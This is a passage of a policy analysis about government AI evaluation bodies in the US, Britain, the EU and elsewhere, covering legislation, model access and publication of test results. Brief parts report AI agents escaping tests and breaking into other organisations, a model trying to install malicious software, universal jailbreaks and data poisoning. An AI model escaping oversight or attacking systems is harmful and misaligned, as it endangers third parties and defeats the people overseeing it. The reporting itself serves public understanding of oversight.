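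The Senate has its own proposal, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators from both parties reintroduced in February 2026. It would authorise the center to develop guidance, standards and performance benchmarks, and create a programme for testing AI systems with the help of the Energy Department's national laboratories. An earlier version got through committee in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*, but did not become law.

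By early December 2026 none of these proposals had become law either. Obernolte and Trahan had split their draft into 11 bills to avoid needing approval from as many as eight committees at once. Those assigned to the Science Committee cleared it over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November that House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

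Democrats will control both chambers in that Congress. Trahan was already reworking the package's most disputed part, the FRONTIER Act, which sets safety rules for the largest models and limits what states can require. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would let states keep their own stricter rules.

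The center's bill got through committee without a vote against it, but its prospects are less certain than that would normally suggest. Its supporters may attach it to a much larger bill, and most of the dispute over that bill is about state law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts openings for bipartisan bills next year but calls their scope and timing uncertain, because Trump would still have to sign them.

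### Should Britain's institute become the regulator?

Before Britain's AI institute was renamed, the government told a parliamentary committee that it would put the institute on a "statutory footing" and consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Media reports at the time described a bill that would make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* discussed this plan.

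Ministers then became vaguer. On 8 July 2025 Clark, a junior minister, told an MP that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Two days later an MP asked whether UK AISI would get statutory powers. Clark replied on 18 July that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Under this approach, the financial regulator would deal with AI in banks and the medicines regulator with AI in medicine. This is a reasonable way to handle most AI, but it doesn't help much with a general-purpose model that someone could use to make a weapon, because that danger isn't confined to one industry.

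In a June 2026 exchange published as the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that UK AISI had tested both models before launch.

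That September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill. It wants a single independent statutory oversight body that could write codes of practice, demand transparency from companies and punish those that break the rules. The committee noted that developers deal with UK AISI voluntarily, so no British regulator can insist on testing a model before its release or stop the release, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee's concerns are broader than the institute's and include privacy, discrimination and people's ability to challenge a decision that an AI system has made about them.

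The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on frontier models. In "Guardrails for growth", published on 18 November, it asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits, according to the Society for Computers and Law.

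ControlAI, a campaign group, would rather make UK AISI the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. This would be quicker in some ways. The institute already has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join, and a second organisation would have to recruit from the same small group. A separate regulator also couldn't rely entirely on UK AISI's judgement, because it would need its own people who understand the tests if a developer disputed a result.

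The case for separating the evaluator from the regulator is still stronger. An evaluator should be free to publish a tentative finding or to say that its test was bad. A regulator has to defend a product ban in court, so if one organisation did both jobs, its lawyers would have good reason to worry about every admission of doubt. Separation also makes it harder for an institute to slant its results to support a decision it has already made.

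Separating the regulator from UK AISI probably won't preserve the institute's easy relationship with developers. A company will be cautious about volunteering information if it knows the institute's findings could lead another public body to ban its model. Parliament would therefore have to give somebody a legal right of access when it creates the regulator. Otherwise the new regulator could make UK AISI's voluntary testing harder and still get little evidence.

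The government has not accepted either committee's plan. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, replied that the announcement had "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

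At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that a dedicated British AI bill should wait for international principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He asked countries to agree on four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and confidence that AI serves good purposes. He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In the meantime, 10 Downing Street asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation.

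There is a decent argument for this order. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British regulator could keep a model out of Britain without stopping anyone from training it elsewhere. A model that escaped its developer's control abroad could still reach Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that these companies are outside Britain's jurisdiction and also wants an international convention.

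But the committee rightly insists that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home. Burnham is asking other governments to agree that independent experts should be able to check what developers are doing. No British law currently gives UK AISI, or anyone else, the right to do this for a new frontier model. His request would be more persuasive if Britain had already tried the rule itself. Agreement among the G20 could also take years, and may never come.

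### How much a statute would protect

A statute would have prevented at least some of the American changes. Trump's September order applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). TechRadar noted that it covers non-statutory documents and keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. If Congress had written the center's name into law, the order alone could not have changed it. A law could protect the center's tasks in the same way, and they matter more than its name. If a statute had required annual reports, Lutnick could not have removed that duty by leaving it out of a press statement.

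South Korea's institute has this protection. A minister who wanted it to stop working on safety evaluation would have to make the case in public and win a vote in the National Assembly to amend Article 12 of the AI Basic Act. The Assembly can do that, and it amended other parts of the Act about a year after passing it.

The EU's arrangement protects the rules more firmly than the organisation. The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision and could reorganise it by another, but it cannot repeal the AI Act's obligations on developers alone. Protecting the obligations is arguably more useful, because which office receives information about developers' models matters less if the law requires developers to hand it over.

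A statute does much less to protect a budget. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission is a statutory body, yet its funding has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, then the minimum it needed to perform its legal functions. The commission told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the freeze amounts to a 35 per cent cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. UK AISI, which has no statute, gets about £66 million a year, while the American center gets $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Political support explains that difference much better than legal status. Even the $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft would be a ceiling that later Congresses could ignore.

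A law also cannot make a government listen to the body it creates. Congress provided for a National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, but as of February 2026 it had not held a public meeting since Trump took office, according to FedScoop. Even if CAISI had been established by statute, the White House could have left it out of Gold Eagle unless the law required its participation.

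Congress might bypass the center too. In November 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make developers submit powerful models for government review before release. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but the NSA would receive and review the models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. If Congress passed these bills along with Obernolte's, the center would be permanent, but other agencies would have the new powers.

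The Kill Switch Act also shows how easily lawmakers can write the wrong definition. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents that happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. As written, the bill might well not apply to the incident that prompted it. South Korea's Act may instead be too broad, since critics say its definition of an AI system could include a spreadsheet.

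The usual remedy is to put the duties in the law and let a regulator or minister update the technical definitions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee seems to want something similar, since it says regulation must become more flexible and would require a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities change materially. But a minister can narrow any definition that the law leaves to them. If a law had obliged the American center to test for "serious risks" and let the commerce secretary define them, Lutnick could still have decided most of what it tested.

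A statute can safely fix things that do not depend on how the technology develops. It can name the person the head of an evaluation body answers to, and require a regular report to the legislature on what the body tested, what it spent and which requests for access companies refused. A government could still underfund or bypass the body, but the report would make either much harder to hide. British MPs had reason to want such a requirement in September 2026, when the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to UK AISI's director that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. By then, members of the US Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments, and they had no legal deadline to hold it to.

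## How the bodies get access to models

A duty to report each year achieves little if an evaluation body has no models to test. Developers keep their newest models on their own servers and decide who can use them, so an evaluator needs either the developer's consent or a law that requires access. The kind of access also affects what evaluators can learn, and it ranges from an ordinary user account to working on site at the developer's office.

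### From an ordinary account to a desk in the office

| What evaluators get | What they can find out | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Whether the protections on a released product hold | What the model could do without those protections |
| An early version | What the model can do, in time to warn people before launch | Whether the version finally released is the same |
| A version with safeguards reduced | How dangerous the model could be in the wrong hands | How hard it is to break the normal safeguards |
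| Internal records | How the company trained and tested the model, and what went wrong | Whether the records are complete |
| Staff on site | Whether the company follows its own safety procedures | What the public will do with the model |

Evaluators can test a publicly released model without anyone's permission, but by then it is too late to affect the launch. They also learn little this way about the models that worry governments most. Anthropic offers its Mythos models, its strongest at hacking and biology, only to organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, so an evaluator who asked Fable to attack a network would mostly learn about the safeguards.

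Early access lets evaluators run long, difficult tests before a model is released to the public. In April 2026, UK AISI published its results for a preview of Mythos, the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The developer may still change a model after such a test, so the results strictly apply only to the version tested.

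Ideally, evaluators get a model both with and without its safeguards. Developers frequently give the American center, CAISI, versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can use these versions to measure a dangerous ability directly, but they need the normal version to find out how easily a criminal could reach that ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, when it tested protections against biological misuse with OpenAI and Anthropic.

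Some dangers are hard to find by testing a model. UK AISI and Anthropic studied data poisoning, in which somebody plants corrupted examples in a model's training data to give it a hidden flaw, and showed that even tiny corruptions can spread through training. A tester could ask a poisoned model thousands of questions without triggering the flaw. Records of where the data came from might show that somebody had the chance to tamper with it. Outsiders also need a company's records to investigate an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model.

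Evaluators who work on site can question the staff as well. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to give these evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees. That includes the systems, data, tools and rooms that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, and candid one-to-one conversations with those staff. An engineer might mention in such a conversation that the company shortened a test to meet a launch date, which testing the model would not reveal.

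### Voluntary agreements

Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer that UK AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025 under its voluntary arrangements with developers, some before release and some after. The government does not usually disclose which ones. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing. This discretion probably reassures companies, but it also lets a company refuse the institute access without the public finding out.

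Early access can be useful even if the institute has no power to stop a launch. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that after the institute tested Mythos and Fable, the government and its National Cyber Security Centre advised British companies and regulators on how to prepare. The minister added that many basic precautions would make the new hacking abilities less effective.

The American center has formal agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It announced the other three, with Google, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that their developers had not released.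 That figure can't be compared directly with the British one because evaluators can test the same model more than once.

The American agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the center can test models in classified settings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Meta still had no agreement in May 2026.

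The Commerce Department removed the online announcement of the three new agreements within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said White House officials had told the center to take it down while they finished an executive order. The agreements seem to remain in place, but the order put other agencies in charge of a second voluntary route to model access.

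### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on access, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

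To determine which models the framework covers, agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model that is bad at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen could fall outside the framework. CAISI's own agreements are broader and cover national security risks in general.

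If a model qualifies under the framework, the developer can give the US government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer works with the government to choose these partners. Public release may come much later.

The Congressional Research Service identified several ways the framework could miss a dangerous model. Developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot easily check how well the framework addresses these problems because the administration has declined to publish it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

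The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory system of licensing or approval for new models. This limits officials' powers under that section but not under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. It sent the company an "is-informed letter", which tells an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to Mythos or Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

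A peer told the House of Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply with a US export control directive. The company disabled two models for everyone, including Americans. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the directive. The Commerce Department ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*.

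In June 2026 the American government was asking developers to give its testers access to their models, while showing that it could force developers to deny access to foreigners. This gave institutes in other countries reason to worry about their own access.

### The EU's legal powers

The EU is the main exception to voluntary access. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

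*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Office's powers build on one another. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Office require a developer to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and other records. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a serious risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. The Office can demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, and can also ask for source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

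These powers are much stronger than those of any British or American evaluator, but Article 92 does not entitle the Office to routinely test every new model before launch. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Commission's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

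The Office first used its powers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The Office sent one set of requests about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Office sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

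In October the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Office has apparently not yet used Article 92 to demand access to a model.

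The October case also raises a legal question about testing before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Some think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. If the Commission reads the law this way, the Office can more easily investigate a model after it escapes than inspect it beforehand. Some duties begin earlier, since a developer must tell the Commission when it knows that it is building one of the most advanced models.

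The Office may also lack the staff to use its powers well, including people who can test the models it has a legal right to access. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Britain's loss of access in autumn 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. In its announcement, the company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to others, including international partners. The Financial Times then reported that UK AISI had not received the model before launch, the first time a developer had held back a major one. Unnamed British officials told the paper they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.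 The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either, but it had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In another passage, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he said that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

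Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is less certain, and it gave no public explanation. It may have been responding to pressure from Washington, or it may have been cautious after the UK AISI test in which Mythos tried to install malicious software. After that test, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get Mythos 5.1, which makes the second explanation less convincing unless Anthropic trusted their security more. The limit to American customers does not fully explain the decision either, because UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

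On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but American agencies might have tested it earlier, so the official's statement could be true.

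The evidence for this request is fairly good, but all of it comes from anonymous sources. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, so people in both governments supported the story. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that neither company would comment and the White House did not reply. The British government neither confirmed nor denied the request in its public statement, quoted in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, but said that UK AISI "continues to work closely" with the American government and both companies. The text of the request is not public, so it is hard to know how firm it was or what would have happened to a company that ignored it.

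On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by Narayan. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called this "a big win for the UK". Narayan put part of this on the record the next day in a speech at Imperial College London, where he said that UK AISI was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", as The Indian Express reported. Infosecurity Magazine described this as a resumption of testing.

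Gemini is Google's model, however, and the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not say which other models were being tested. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, and when reporters asked about it, Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute "will be able to test the latest generation". Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the first press reports and the news that it had ended. Access may have stopped earlier, and access to Anthropic's newest models may have been restored later or only in part.

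Even with these gaps, the episode shows a limit on every national mandate. The British government can instruct UK AISI to test frontier models, but it cannot compel an American developer to supply them if the American government objects. In this case, an informal request seems to have been enough. Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously, because it had lost the use of two models for more than two weeks in June after an order from Washington.

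### Would a law have changed the outcome?

After the Mythos 5.1 report, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on models that companies volunteer "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. To reach American companies, a British statute, such as the one the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later proposed, would have to bar them from selling a model in Britain until UK AISI had tested it, because it could not force them to send the model to Britain.

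A threat to ban Mythos 5.1 in Britain would not have helped, because Anthropic was not offering the model there and would have lost nothing. Europe's experience is consistent with this but is weak evidence. ENISA lacked the model even though the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for a month, but ENISA does not hold those powers itself, and the Office is not known to have demanded the model.

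A law requiring British testing would have mattered more for models that companies wanted to sell in Britain. The White House had reportedly asked only that American agencies go first, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have complied with both the request and the law by delaying their British launch until UK AISI had tested the models. Without such a law, a company can satisfy the White House, skip the British test and launch in Britain on the same day as everywhere else.

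The problem is harder if Washington forbids the test outright. It could replace its request with a licence requirement, as it did in June, and a developer would then break American law by giving UK AISI the model. No British fine would make breaking that law worthwhile. Britain could still keep the model off its market, but its own companies and hospitals would lose a leading AI system while their American competitors kept it. The EU can make this threat more credibly because more of a developer's revenue is at stake. Doing so would also strain its relations with Washington, as Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

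The best time to pass such a law was probably before the dispute. In February 2025, when ministers still planned to make voluntary testing mandatory, Peter Kyle was confident that Trump would not object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. If the law had passed then, developers might by now treat a British test as an ordinary step in a launch. By September 2026 Trump was dismissing worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and a new British requirement would look much more like a challenge to him.

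UK AISI also has some leverage that does not depend on law. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, American developers lose some of the best available testing when they exclude UK AISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was more pessimistic, writing that any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset. Britain regained at least some access, reportedly by lobbying, but this does not assure it of access to the next model.

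### Private assessors inside the companies

Companies could instead let private organisations do the checking. By September 2026 several frontier developers had called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, welcomed this but set conditions. They said an evaluator should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on its findings. It should also be free to publish, with only limited and temporary redactions by the company, and be protected from retaliation.

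An embedded assessor may learn more than a government laboratory that tests a model from outside, particularly about training, security and staff behaviour. But unless a law requires the arrangement, the company chooses whom to admit and can decline to renew the invitation. An assessor who depends on that invitation for most of its income has a reason to be lenient. The signatories want funding that would continue even after an unflattering report, and they regard embedded evaluation as a supplement to other outside scrutiny.

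Governments can also cut off private assessors' access. The June export directive covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic itself, so a British assessor in the company's San Francisco office would presumably have lost access along with everyone in London. An American assessor could have continued once Anthropic had restored the model for approved American organisations, but foreign governments would then be relying on an American working at an American company's invitation.

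The White House accord of autumn 2026 falls short of the letter's requests. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also said they would try to prevent their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways. These promises address the summer's escapes quite directly, because nobody had intended what those agents did. They are less suited to preventing misuse, since a model can work as intended and still help a stranger plan an attack. To assess that risk, an auditor would have to test for dangerous abilities, as UK AISI and CAISI do, and would need access to much of the same secret knowledge about weapons.

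## Who is allowed to see the results

When evaluators find a way around a model's safeguards, they have to tell the developer exactly how they did it so that the developer can fix the problem. Publishing those details would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Evaluators therefore tend to release their results in several versions, and the public usually gets the least detailed one.

### From the developer to the public

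*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), distinguishes three audiences. Developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities. Governments, other evaluators and oversight bodies can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The public should get enough information to understand a result, but nothing that would help an attacker.

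Developers also control some of what the public learns. Leading companies release a new model with a "system card" that describes the model and how they and others tested it. The cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI may still have found some, because the company writes the card and could have left out CAISI's findings, either by its own choice or at CAISI's request.

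Executive Order 14409 set up the voluntary American review of frontier models. Senator Budd, a Republican, noted in a letter to the White House that the order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026). A developer could therefore submit a model for review and never see some or all of the results.

Governments see their own evaluators' results but don't always use them. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department's export directive took them offline in June 2026. Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on that decision. UK AISI appears to have more influence inside its government. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

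Allied governments depend on each other's goodwill to see test results. Britain and the United States have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, and in July 2026 their institutes published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. But under the Bletchley promise to share results, each government decides when sharing is appropriate.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

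In early June 2026, White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction, citing people familiar with the matter, in a story carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

Security was probably only part of the reason. According to the same story, some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and were upset that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Several of CAISI's published reports were about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, so those reports seem unlikely to have revealed American secrets.

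Budd made a similar point on 26 June. He supported a larger role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

Publication resumed in July, at least for Chinese models. On 17 July, CAISI released a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (NIST, 2026). The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) followed six days later.

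The reports then seem to have stopped again. Congress began asking about the missing assessments in August, and on 8 November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center's page at NIST, which already uses the name it took in the autumn, still shows the GLM-5.2 report as its news. This is only weak evidence that publication stopped, because the page also omits the later Kimi assessment.

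CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also makes the halt harder to justify. It compares the Chinese model with named American ones. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7 and a preview of Mythos 57.2. CAISI published those figures in July, so a hacking score is apparently not too dangerous in itself to release, at least for a model that is a few months old.

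Publishing reports only on a rival's models also gives foreign governments a misleading picture, even if each report is accurate. They will see every weakness the center finds in Chinese AI and very few of those it finds in American AI.

### The unreleased testing framework

The White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models by the beginning of August 2026. On 4 August it invited several large technology companies to Washington to go through the document. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details.

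Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Outsiders could not tell from this what the agencies tested or found.

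Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, thought there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to get the framework. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or the public. The claim about releases is probably too strong for a voluntary scheme. The claim about customers is fairer, because developers choose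 their early "trusted partners" together with the government.

The government refused the request on 30 October, despite having reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal:

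- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal deliberations.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages long, is the record that the government says covers the framework's legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government said it had drawn these names from confidential customer lists.

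Refusing to name the organisations with early access to a hacking tool is reasonable, since the list would be valuable to spies and to competitors of the company that supplies it. Withholding the entire framework is much harder to defend, because the government has already described the terms to companies that are free to decline them, and developers outside that group can't find out what the review would involve.

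### What Britain, the EU and Canada disclose

UK AISI publishes some of its results in detail. On 1 December 2026 it reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

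The institute was just as open about the weaknesses of its test. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and no human defenders were watching the network. It had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected services more easily than intended. A government that read only the success rate would overestimate the danger to a real company.

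The National Cyber Security Centre published advice on the same day as the report, so the public got the finding along with some help interpreting it. The centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to reconsider their risks but warned them not to take the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended network.

Publication is still selective, because the government usually doesn't name the models that UK AISI has tested. Readers of the published reports can't tell whether the unpublished ones are more worrying.

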